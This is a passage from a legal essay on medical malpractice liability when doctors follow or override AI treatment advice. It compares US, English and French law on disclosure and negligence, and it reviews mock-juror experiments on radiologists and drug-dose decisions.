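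That right comes from the GDPR, and a hospital can override an objection if it has compelling grounds. The guide warns that patients who learn about AI in advance may refuse tools that have become indispensable for some procedures, and it says staff should be able to explain the benefits. But a patient can't object to a system he hasn't heard of, and French law allows his doctor to tell him about it after it has run. The right would be more useful to him if the hospital told him about the system when he booked the appointment.

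### What the prostate patient would learn

In California the patient would get no notice that an AI system had advised his doctor, because the doctor spoke to him herself and no AI generated a message to him. If the hospital had also used a language model to write him a letter about his cancer, he would see a disclaimer only if no licensed professional had read the letter first. That disclaimer would be about who wrote the letter and wouldn't mention who chose the treatment.

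In Texas, the patient would learn that his doctor used AI. The notice could be a single sentence. It would not have to include the fact that the system recommended surgery, that nobody can explain the recommendation, or that the system performs poorly for men over 75.

In France, the prostate patient would learn that his doctor used AI and perhaps what it concluded. The draft guide suggests three levels of information. The first is a poster or web page for all patients. The second is a sentence in the patient's report naming the system and the doctor who supervised it. The third is full information beforehand, for systems that pose significant risks. The guide's example is care based mainly on an AI prediction, with no other clinical data that a human could check. The prostate doctor has a biopsy and a scan, so a hospital might decide the second level is enough, though an irreversible operation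 is a strong reason to choose the third.

The differences matter more if the system recommended surveillance and the doctor operated anyway. In Texas, she must still disclose that she used AI, but not what it advised. The French duty to pass on the resulting interpretation could mean that the man is told of the disagreement, if a court thought disclosure "appropriate" in such a case. He might also learn of it from his medical record, where the guide recommends keeping the system's results.

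### Whether a missing notice helps him win damages

HB 149 bars private lawsuits over violations, and SB 1188 and AB 3030 provide only for enforcement by public authorities. The patient could try suing for negligence and citing the violation, because many American courts treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself if the statute aims to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The hospital would reply that a notice law is meant to inform patients, not to prevent unnecessary operations, and I expect this would usually succeed.

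SB 1188 could be more useful in a consent claim, as evidence that AI use is material, because the legislature thought it important enough to require disclosure. AB 3030 gives a patient much weaker support, because California's legislature exempted messages that doctors review.

Even then, he must prove that the notice would have changed his decision. In the earlier calculation, full disclosure gave him only a 42% chance of avoiding surgery. A bare statement that "your doctor uses AI" would prompt fewer men to seek a second opinion. If half as many did, his chance would fall to 21%.

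At those odds, an American court would normally award him nothing for the injury. French courts can treat a failure to inform as the loss of a chance to refuse and award a matching share of the damages, so he could recover about a fifth of his loss on the same 21%. The GDPR also lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of their data rights, but he would still have to connect the breach to the operation.

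A notice may help a patient find a defendant more than it helps him prove a breach. Renner and colleagues observe that patients who aren't informed can't exercise their rights, including the right to bring any claim against the system's manufacturer. The Texan knows from the start that an AI system was used and can ask who made it. The Californian may not find out unless he consults a lawyer who obtains the hospital's records.

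## When following or overriding the advice is negligent

A patient who learns that his doctor used AI still has to prove that she was careless. American courts compare her conduct either with what doctors usually do or with what a reasonable doctor would have done. English courts ask whether a responsible group of doctors would support what she did. The difference matters because an AI system can outperform ordinary practice long before most doctors use it.

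### Custom and reasonable care in the United States

In most negligence cases, following the usual practice of a trade is some evidence of care but not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

Doctors were exempt from this rule for most of the twentieth century. As Peters (2024) explains in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, courts let the profession set its own standard through customary practice. They doubted that jurors could judge medical methods, and they trusted doctors to put patients before profit. Some states still take this approach. In 2017 Wisconsin's highest court affirmed a decision that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

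In other states, the test is what a reasonable physician would have done. By 2000, 21 jurisdictions had either expressly rejected reliance on custom or endorsed this test, according to Peters. Wyoming's highest court reasoned that negligence is no more excusable because other doctors are negligent in the same way. Most states now use similar wording in their model jury instructions, even where appeal judges still write about custom. Custom is also hard to prove, because an expert witness rarely knows what share of doctors would have acted as the defendant did.

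The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes restatements of the law, which courts often follow but don't have to. ALI members approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law in May 2024 (ALI, *Torts*, 2024). The ALI has finished the drafting but was still preparing the official text in August 2026. Section 5 of the restatement requires a doctor to provide care that her peers would regard as competent in her situation.

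Under this definition, custom is often good evidence of competence, but an obsolete custom doesn't protect a doctor. An early draft presumed that custom set the standard, but the drafters removed the presumption after strong opposition, mainly from the plaintiffs' side. Peters would have preferred "reasonable physician", but he thinks the two tests work in much the same way. Aaron, Robertson and King add in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) that the restatement embraces evidence-based guidelines, but they expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

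None of these tests lets jurors invent their own medical rules. The patient normally needs a qualified doctor to testify about the standard. *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?* (Sullivan and Schweikart, 2019) lists the materials such a witness can use, including research findings, FDA statements and guidelines from medical societies. Jurors also tend to give doctors the benefit of the doubt. Peters reports that patients win only about half of the jury trials that independent medical reviewers think they should win.

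### Bolam and Bolitho in England

The UK Supreme Court dropped the *Bolam* test for deciding what patients must be told, but the test still governs diagnosis and treatment. Berz (2026) sets out its history in the Medical Law Review article *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. In the original 1957 case, a patient had electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint and suffered severe injuries. Doctors at the time disagreed about the right precautions. The defendants were not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what they had done.

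*Bolitho* (1997) limited this protection. A child died after doctors failed to intubate him, and experts disagreed about whether intubation would have been right. The House of Lords held that the expert opinion supporting a doctor must have a logical basis, meaning that the experts must have weighed the risks and benefits. The defence won because its experts' view was reasonable. But in *Marriott* (1999) the court examined a doctor's reasons for not referring a patient for available diagnostic tests, and found the decision indefensible because it risked very serious harm, even though the chance was small.

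Guidelines are important evidence in negligence cases. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses treatments and technologies for the National Health Service. A doctor who follows its guidance normally has strong evidence that she acted reasonably, and one who departs from it needs to explain why.

### Eight outcomes for a doctor with AI advice

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies ordinary malpractice law to eight situations. Its example is a patient with ovarian cancer who needs bevacizumab. The standard dose is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight every three weeks. *AI on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) gives the non-standard dose as 75 mg.

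The table assumes that the doctor must choose one of these doses and that the wrong one injures the patient.

| Dose the AI recommends | Right dose for this patient | What the doctor does | Result | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mg | 15 mg | Follows, gives 15 mg | Patient does well | No |
| 15 mg | 15 mg | Rejects, gives 75 mg | Injury | Probably |
| 15 mg | 75 mg | Follows, gives 15 mg | Injury | Probably not |
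| 15 mg | 75 mg | Rejects, gives 75 mg | Patient does well | No |
| 75 mg | 75 mg | Follows, gives 75 mg | Patient does well | No |
| 75 mg | 75 mg | Rejects, gives 15 mg | Injury | Probably not |
| 75 mg | 15 mg | Follows, gives 75 mg | Injury | Probably |
| 75 mg | 15 mg | Rejects, gives 15 mg | Patient does well | No |

Four of these patients do well and have no injury to sue over. They include the woman whose doctor gave five times the usual dose against the AI's advice and turned out to be right.

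The other four patients are injured. If the AI correctly recommends the standard dose and the doctor gives 75 mg instead, she faces a high risk of liability, because she departed from ordinary practice and ignored correct advice. If the AI wrongly recommends the standard dose and she gives it, her risk is fairly low, because other competent doctors would have done the same.

The same reasoning protects a doctor who rejects a correct recommendation of 75 mg. If she follows an incorrect recommendation of 75 mg, she is probably liable, because the AI's advice doesn't make an unusual dose standard.

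The AI's advice doesn't affect any of these answers, since the last column depends only on the dose and the result. A doctor who always gives 15 mg is never liable, so the safest way to use AI is "as a confirmatory tool", a phrase Ridley quotes in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*.

That caution can hurt patients. Suppose the system recommends the higher dose for ten women and is right about eight. If their doctors follow the advice, two women are injured and both have a good claim. If their doctors refuse, eight are injured and none has a good claim. Refusing therefore protects the doctors from liability, even though it injures four times as many women.

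The grid treats the standard of care as a single known dose, which suits a custom-based test better than a reasonable-physician test. It also predicts what the law requires, not how jurors will decide. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested jurors' decisions.

The prostate patient's case doesn't fit the grid, because surgery and surveillance are both ordinary care for many men with localised cancer. American courts recognise two schools of thought about some treatments, and *Bolam* leads to the same result in England. The doctor is therefore not negligent merely because she chose the option that turned out worse. Even if the man proves that she followed the system without thinking, she can reply that a careful doctor might have operated too. A man of 80 would have a better claim if few competent surgeons would operate at his age and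 the doctor knew that the system was unreliable for men over 75.

### When ignoring the AI becomes a breach

In a passage that HealthExec quotes, Price and colleagues predict that doctors will be able to defend themselves by pointing to AI advice well before courts hold them liable for rejecting it. This order makes sense because a doctor who follows the AI needs support from some competent colleagues, but a patient whose doctor rejected it has to show that competent doctors no longer reject such advice.

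In October 2025, Sara Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that AI was not yet part of the standard of care but might be soon. She still recommended using it to confirm a doctor's own judgement.

The case for a duty to use AI gets stronger as the systems improve. Berz cites a Microsoft system that reached up to 85% accuracy on case studies where experienced doctors scored less than a quarter as high. She also cites a study of 2,100 written cases in which groups of AI models outperformed 85% of doctors, and groups combining AI and doctors did better still. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023), Elliot Fishman says AI is over 30% better than the best human readers at finding early breast cancer on mammograms, and asks how he could not use it.

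AI systems can perform much worse in a real hospital. Berz cites research by Pias and colleagues in which hospital prediction models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. A patient who says his doctor should have followed an AI system's advice therefore needs results showing how that system performed on similar patients.

The duty would probably arise later in states that rely on custom. Peters notes that fifteen years after a major study showed that tight control of blood glucose reduced the complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year. If doctors adopted a better AI system that slowly, a custom-based test could, for more than a decade, protect those who ignored it. Under the ALI's test, a patient's expert could argue sooner that ignoring the system was no longer competent.

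Guidelines could also speed up the change. Brian Anderson, head of the nonprofit Coalition for Health AI, told Bloomberg Tax in *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* that patients will be able to sue over a failure to use AI once professional groups include its use in their standards.

Berz argues that doctors in England should have a duty to follow AI advice only if the system is lawful to use, suitable for the patient and endorsed by a body such as NICE, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why the system made its recommendation. Better average accuracy alone should not be enough. If a system meets these conditions, a doctor who departs from its advice should have to explain why. The doctor could say that the patient differs from the people the system was designed for, but vague unease would not be enough.

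One of Berz's reasons is that a system that is more accurate than the average doctor may not be more accurate than the doctor being sued. Suppose an outstanding urologist picks the better option for 93 men in 100. She would harm her patients if she always deferred to a system that is right for 90. But few doctors have a reliable measure of their own accuracy, and negligence law normally compares a doctor with an ordinary competent one. The argument therefore helps a doctor who can show that she is exceptional much more than one who only believes she is.

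Her concern about minorities is stronger, because a system can improve results overall while making them worse for people with rare conditions or people missing from its training data. A duty to follow the system's advice every time would require doctors to knowingly harm those patients.

Fear of liability may change doctors' behaviour before any court recognises a duty. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) describes the danger of "routine deferment", where doctors follow AI against their own judgement because they expect a court to compare them with it. Other doctors may avoid consulting AI at all. Johns Hopkins Medicine notes that a doctor who consults AI in a very uncertain case and then rejects its advice may face legal risk if the patient is harmed. Under the grid she should not be liable if she gave standard care, but the patient's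 lawyer could still show the jury that she had rejected correct advice.

### Unusual advice with strong evidence and no explanation

Suppose instead that the man's prostate cancer is aggressive, and nearly every urologist would treat it immediately. The system recommends surveillance, and nobody can explain why. But the developer has run a large randomised trial at hospitals that did not supply the training data. In the trial, men with similar cancers lived just as long when their doctors followed the system as with ordinary care, and far fewer had surgery. The doctor follows the advice, the cancer spreads, and the man sues.

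In a state that relies on custom, her expert witness can offer little support because he can't testify that urologists usually watch such cancers. If a respectable minority now follow the system, he can argue that there are two schools of thought. Peters notes that courts have found ways to protect doctors who take part in well-supervised clinical trials, but she wasn't treating this man in a trial.

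The expert can do much more under a reasonable-physician test. He can testify that competent doctors choose treatments by comparing results in trials, and that this trial included men of the same age with the same type of cancer. He can add that the urologist found nothing unusual about her patient and monitored him properly. Peters thinks scientifically defensible innovation is safer under this test than under one based on custom. Under the ALI's wording, the expert should also show that other urologists would regard her decision as competent, so an endorsement from their professional society would help more than his personal opinion.

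On cross-examination, the patient's lawyer will ask why the system recommended surveillance for this man, and the expert will have to answer that nobody knows. The lawyer will then ask how the doctor could tell that the patient wasn't an exception. She couldn't, but a doctor who prescribes a drug because of trial results can't usually tell that either.

That reply depends on the kind of evidence the developer has. This trial compared following the system with ordinary care. If the developer had shown only that the system predicted survival accurately from old records, the lawyer could bring up the pneumonia model, which gave asthma patients low risk scores because they had been treated intensively. A prediction that men with aggressive cancer will survive may likewise hold only for men who were treated.

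Berz's account of English law is less favourable to the doctor. If NICE had endorsed the system for men like this one, following it would normally be reasonable. Without an endorsement, she needs a responsible body of doctors who would have done the same. Berz also thinks a doctor may have to investigate further when there is no visible reason for the advice and a mistake could be grave. If ordinary tests support the advice, she can follow it even though nobody can explain it. Here the ordinary tests show an aggressive cancer, which is the usual reason to operate.

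*Bolitho* seems to leave more room for a defence than this. It requires experts to weigh risks and benefits, and a good trial lets them do that without knowing how the system works. Berz distrusts AI validation partly because current standards give doctors much less assurance than drug regulation does, and such a trial would largely remove that concern.

Her requirement of an explanation also has a practical weakness. She suggests meeting it with tools such as scores for each input's influence or a simplified copy of the model, though she accepts that these don't remove the opacity. A court that insisted on such explanations could favour a doctor who had a plausible but false explanation over one who relied on an excellent trial.

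### What reasonable checking involves

A doctor can check the evidence for an AI system and whether its advice suits her patient, even when nobody can see the system's reasoning. Sullivan and Schweikart describe Price's proposal that hospitals and clinicians should have a duty to take care when evaluating black-box algorithms and validating their results. The hospital would have to do most of the validation, because a single doctor lacks the data and training. Berz also puts much of this burden on the institutions that approve and endorse AI.

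Her article and the earlier evidence on accuracy suggest that a doctor should ask at least these questions:

- Does the system have the necessary approval, and do its instructions cover this use?
- Did the tests include patients like this one, and how accurate was it for them?
- Is the information it used about the patient correct and up to date?
- Does its advice fit the patient's history, examination and other test results?
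- If it doesn't fit, or a mistake would be very serious, could another test or a colleague help?

In the prostate case, the doctor would compare the tumour size on the screen with the radiologist's report and look up the system's results for men of the patient's age. These checks would take a few minutes, a small burden before an irreversible operation.

Berz gives the example of a doctor who stops investigating because an AI tool wrongly finds no sign of a brain tumour, and the delay causes irreversible harm. If NICE had endorsed the tool and the patient was within its limits, relying on it would normally be reasonable. The doctor would be much more exposed to liability if the tool's instructions told her to verify negative results in patients like this one, or if he had symptoms that the result didn't explain.

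A clinician must also understand what a result means. Berz gives figures for a routine mammogram in a group where 1% of women have breast cancer. The test detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, it would correctly flag nine of the ten with cancer and wrongly flag about 89 of the other 990. A woman with a positive result therefore has about a 9% chance of cancer. A clinician who told her the chance was 90% would be making a serious mistake, even though the test had worked as expected.

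A sensible duty to check would require a doctor to look for specific signs that the advice is wrong, and would let her follow it if she found none. She would not have to make the whole decision again. In the earlier calculation, a doctor who looked at the evidence and decided for herself sometimes did slightly worse than one who always followed the system.

The clinician should also record what she did. In the English case *Keefe*, an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise assessments, so the court looked more favourably on the injured worker's evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, the court refused to draw an inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz concludes that courts may hold gaps in AI records against a defendant who should have kept them, though the patient still has to prove his case.

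These records may soon matter in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article by Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The regulator of UK doctors has also received complaints about misuse of AI. Sokol advises doctors who accept or reject AI advice to record a reason other than that the system gave it. In the prostate case, writing "the system recommended surgery" would not be enough. It would be much better to note that the man was 62, that the scan and biopsy agreed, and that the system had performed well for men his age.

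### Errors that no doctor could detect

State medical boards license and discipline American doctors. In April 2024 their national federation, the FSMB, adopted the AI policy *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). According to Akin Gump's *Federation of State Medical Boards Outlines Guidelines for Physician's Use of AI* (2024), its main rule is that physicians are accountable for how they use AI and for the outcomes. They should use it to supplement their decisions, not replace them. Payne (2024) reports in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* that physicians are accountable even if the hospital supplied the system.

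A patient's expert could cite the policy as evidence of what the profession expects, although it doesn't determine the outcome of a malpractice claim. The doctor could not defend herself simply by saying that the computer chose the treatment.

Many doctors would consider this unfair. Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, point out that users who can't understand how a system reached its output may be unable to recognise and correct mistakes. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin call this a "no-win" situation, according to Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025). Doctors have to rely on tools they may not understand and then take full responsibility for the results.

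The usual reply is that the doctor chose to rely on the system. She knew she couldn't see its reasons, and she could have asked a colleague or used her own judgement. The patient had no such choice and may not have known the doctor was using AI. This is a good reason to hold her responsible for using an untested system or ignoring a published warning. It is weaker if her hospital requires her to use the system, and weaker still if a court would find her negligent for ignoring it.

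The reply also doesn't show that she was careless. Berz explains that a patient need not prove that the doctor could have foreseen the exact mistake, only that kind of mistake. But reasonable people may accept a small risk for a large benefit. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road, and the House of Lords held that the club was not negligent. Likewise, a doctor may reasonably use a well-tested system even though she can foresee that it will sometimes be wrong.

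Suppose the words "for surgery" in a referral letter produced the recommendation in the prostate case. The doctor checked the man's details, the system's record for his age group and the other clinical evidence, and found nothing wrong. A medical board can still consider her accountable for the decision, but a court applying ordinary negligence law should find that she met the standard of care. The man would then have to look for fault in the hospital's choice of system or for a defect in the software.

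## How mock jurors judge doctors who used AI

In an American trial, a jury would normally decide whether the prostate doctor met the standard of care. Hardly any malpractice cases involving medical AI have reached a jury, since most claims settle and the rest take years. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to read invented cases and judge the doctor. Their answers are also relevant to settlements, because both sides negotiate based on what they think a jury would do.

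### Accepting or rejecting a drug dose

Tobia and colleagues ran the experiment closest to treatment advice. In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 US adults, matched to the population by age, race and sex. Each read one version of the ovarian cancer case from the grid of eight outcomes that Price, Gerke and Cohen drew up in 2019. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

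Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They added 248 German hospital doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries.

| AI's advice and the doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
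|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The American ratings suggest that jurors care both about whether the treatment was standard and about whether the doctor followed the AI. Tobia and colleagues checked whether some participants cared only about the first factor and others only about the second. That split would have produced two clusters of ratings in cases where only one factor favored the doctor, but they found one cluster. When asked directly, 77% of participants rated the importance of both factors at or above the midpoint of the scale.

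Mock jurors in 2020 slightly preferred a doctor who followed unusual advice to one who rejected it. In 2023 the Americans, the Germans and the German doctors all judged the two about equally. Both results differ from the grid, which favours the doctor who rejects the advice. The 2020 participants gave similar answers when asked what most doctors would have done, so the same pattern might appear in a state that relies on custom.

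The penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank between the two American studies, from 1.90 points to 0.71. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the second study also worded its question differently. Tobia and colleagues also excluded 693 people who failed questions about the facts of the case. If the four groups started out the same size, the exclusions removed about 22% of the people who read about a doctor accepting the standard dose and 45% of those who read about one rejecting the unusual dose. Such uneven losses can undo the benefit of random assignment, but the results held when the researchers included everyone.

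The original prostate case resembles the first row, because the doctor accepted advice to give a common treatment. Jurors would probably judge her favorably. If the system had recommended surveillance and she had operated, no row would fit exactly, since surgery is common too. The closest would be the last row, where jurors judged the doctor most harshly.

### When the AI catches what a radiologist misses

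A second group, led by Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird at Brown University, studied missed diagnoses. The journal NEJM AI published their first experiment in 2025, and *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the full results. Of the 1,334 US adults they recruited, 652 read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who had missed lung cancer. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff (the patient or his family).

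The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of each case, two of which included an error rate for the AI. A false discovery rate is the share of the AI's alarms that are false, and a false omission rate is the share of its all-clears that are wrong. If a system checked 1,000 scans for brain bleeds and flagged 100, the rates in the experiment would mean that 50 of the flagged patients had no bleed and nine of the 900 cleared patients did have one.

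| What participants read about the AI | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Mock jurors judged the radiologist most harshly when the AI had found the abnormality she missed. When the AI had missed it too, they were not more lenient with her than with a radiologist who had used no AI, to a statistically significant degree. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic, so they judge a doctor harshly for contradicting it until they learn that it makes mistakes.

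Disclosing the error rates made a large difference in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case the changes were 6 or 7 points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people in each group. The researchers think the severity of the outcome may explain why the two cases differed.

The 1% figure reminds jurors that the AI makes mistakes, but it may also have helped the radiologist by showing that the AI seldom misses a bleed. Jurors could fairly infer that this one was probably hard to see. The effect of the 50% figure is harder to justify. An alarm from this system means that the patient has an even chance of a brain bleed before the radiologist looks at the scan, which is a good reason to look very carefully. Yet participants who learned this were about as lenient as those who read about no AI at all. A patient's lawyer would do well to explain to the jury what an even chance means.

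Error rates could also help a doctor who overrides treatment advice. If the prostate patient were over 75, the doctor's lawyer would want to tell the jury how often the system is wrong for men of that age, but would have to get the figure from the developer or the hospital.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the Brown team's next experiment, changed what the radiologist did. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors needed to rule out a brain bleed before giving him a clot-dissolving drug, because the drug makes bleeding worse. The AI correctly flagged a bleed on his scan, but the radiologist saw none. Doctors gave him the drug, which left him with irreversible brain damage.

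Among participants told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient. That fell to 74 of 140 (52.9%) among those told that she had read it first without the AI and then again with its result. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that 52.9% is close to the earlier experiment's result for a radiologist who used no AI.

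The study didn't test why. Jurors may think two readings are more careful, or they may respect an opinion the radiologist formed alone. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the radiologist who read the scan twice was also the only one who read it without the AI. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports another suggestion, that a single reading looks like passive deference to the AI, but this doesn't fit the case because the radiologist contradicted the AI both times.

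A hospital could apply the same idea to treatment by having doctors record their own recommendation before the system shows its advice. The prostate doctor could then show the jury that she had thought about the case herself. Nobody has tested whether this would persuade jurors in a treatment case, and it could backfire. If she recorded "surveillance" but then followed the system and operated, the patient's lawyer will ask why she abandoned the right answer.

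### Advice that nobody can explain

None of these experiments compared AI advice given with reasons to the same advice given without them. *Explainability matters* (2025) discusses the question in theory but has no data from jurors. It argues that liability may shift between the manufacturer and the doctor or hospital depending on how automated the system is, what it is for and how well anyone can explain it. It also argues that following the AI looks legally safer.

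Opacity could help or hurt a doctor who followed bad advice. Jurors might excuse a mistake that nobody could have spotted, or they might blame her for acting on reasons she didn't know. Opacity should more clearly help a doctor who rejected good advice, because she had no reasons to weigh against her own findings. Jurors would probably be harsher if she had ignored a convincing explanation.

### Dividing blame between the doctor, the hospital and the software company

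Most of the experiments asked jurors to judge only the doctor. Surveys suggest that the doctor would still take much of the blame if there were other defendants. *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* asked 500 people who would be responsible if a mental health professional used AI and made a medical error, and more than 80% named the professional. But when asked who should make sure the software is safe, 45.8% named the company that created it, 27% the professional and 14.6% the health system. A jury might therefore be willing to blame the developer if the patient's lawyer argues that the product was unsafe.

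The prostate patients whom Koshmanova and colleagues interviewed also wanted a doctor to be answerable. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. The physicians accepted this but pointed out that they don't control how the systems are designed or work.

People blame a hospital more for an injury when AI was involved. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one with 299 people, nearly all British, and another with about 600, mostly British or American. In the first, participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more willing to sue it, if AI had contributed to the injury than if a doctor had acted alone. They judged the hospital most harshly if the AI had acted alone.

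Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes the second experiment, which compared three ways for a doctor and an AI system to work together. The AI could do the main work under light supervision, produce a result for the doctor to review, or feed into an assessment that the doctor was making independently. The first two did not measurably reduce the blame on the hospital compared with AI alone. The third reduced it to about the level for a doctor without AI, although the fall in willingness to sue was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The prostate doctor is in the second position if she only reviews what the system recommends. The participants imagined deciding whether to complain or sue, not serving as jurors, so the results are better evidence of how many claims a hospital might face than of who would win them.

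Jurors may also want to blame the AI system itself, which the law doesn't allow. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 US participants cases about generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping and deleted business files. None involved a doctor. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the person using the AI, the company that supplied it and the AI itself, and 36% gave the AI a share in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

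One participant had assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Giving the AI's share to the company would have raised the company's share to 55%, but this person cut it to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. Participants moved blame to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, though many of them only scaled up everyone's share to reach 100%. After allowing for that, the victim or the user still gained blame in 26 of 95 judgements.

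In a hospital, the user would be the doctor. A patient who was scanned has usually done nothing a jury could blame them for, so the AI's share of the blame would probably go to the doctor or the hospital, though this is a guess from cases about other things. Dina, Tent and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistance to Autonomy*, plan a closer test in which 300 Romanian adults will rate the responsibility of the surgeon, the hospital and the developer as AI takes over more of the planning of facial surgery. The researchers had collected no data when they published the plan.

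### How well these experiments predict verdicts

Mock jurors read a few paragraphs and answer alone, while real jurors listen to witnesses for days, hear experts from both sides, get detailed instructions from a judge and argue with each other. The experiments included only small parts of this process. The 2026 radiology study defined the duty of care for participants, and Tacconelli and colleagues told theirs to assume that the doctor's decision had caused the harm. Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both drug-dose studies, says in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that liability also depends on expert testimony and how jurors interact.

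Expert testimony could shrink the effect of AI. A radiologist who testifies that most of her colleagues would have missed the bleed gives jurors a better guide than the AI's alarm. But the effect could also grow during jury deliberation. Suppose courts draw 12 jurors at random and whichever side starts with a majority wins. The patient starts with a majority in about 95% of juries if 75% of the public would side with him, but in only about 47% if 53% would. Real juries are less mechanical, but a moderate shift in individual opinion can produce a large shift in verdicts.

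The percentages are a poor forecast of real verdicts. Over half of the participants sided with the patient even when no AI was involved, while patients in real malpractice trials win less often than independent reviewers think they should. The differences between versions of the same case are more reliable than any single percentage.

The prostate case also differs from every case shown to mock jurors so far, because none involved two accepted treatments and an AI system that recommended one of them. In the radiology cases, everyone can see the right answer afterwards, because the bleed was on the scan. The drug-dose studies are about treatment, but they tell participants which dose is standard.

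### Defensive medicine

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order a test or choose a treatment mainly to protect themselves from a lawsuit. The radiology results give them a reason to do this whenever they disagree with AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. He expects radiologists to defer to the AI and order follow-up scans, which cost money and worry patients.

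Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* had similar fears. One gave the example of a tool that flags a patient as a suicide risk before the doctor has talked to him. A doctor who found nothing alarming in the conversation might still keep him in hospital, in case the tool was right.

Some of this caution would be good for patients. A second look at a scan is a small burden compared with a missed brain bleed. In the prostate case, though, the defensive choice could be an operation. If the system recommends surgery and the doctor prefers surveillance, she may operate because a jury would more easily forgive needless surgery that the AI recommended than a cancer that spread after she ignored its advice.

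How much harm this pressure does depends on whether the doctor or the system is more accurate. In the earlier invented figures, the system is usually right when it disagrees with the doctor, so pressure to follow it would help more men than it hurt. But it would be more likely to hurt than help a man of 80, because the doctor is more accurate than the system at that age.

Price, Gerke and Cohen note in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) that fear of liability could slow the adoption of AI. Tobia and colleagues think this is less likely given their results, though they didn't ask mock jurors about a doctor who had no AI.

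In the brain bleed study, a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found fared worse with mock jurors than one who missed it without using AI. If the AI had missed the bleed too, it was uncertain whether having used it helped her. These results apply only after a patient has come to harm, and a good AI system prevents some of that harm, so using AI could still reduce the number of cases she loses. Suppose every missed bleed led to a trial, and the AI had flagged every bleed that the radiologist still missed. She would lose 72.9% of her cases with AI, compared with 56.3% without it, but she would lose fewer cases overall if using the AI cut the number of bleeds she missed by more than about 23%.

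## When warning the doctor protects the software maker

If the doctor in the prostate case was careful, her patient may have to sue the company that built the AI system. He could claim, for example, that the company failed to warn of the system's weaknesses. In most of the United States, the company could respond that it owed its warnings only to the doctor. This defense is called the learned intermediary doctrine, and courts developed it mainly for drugs.

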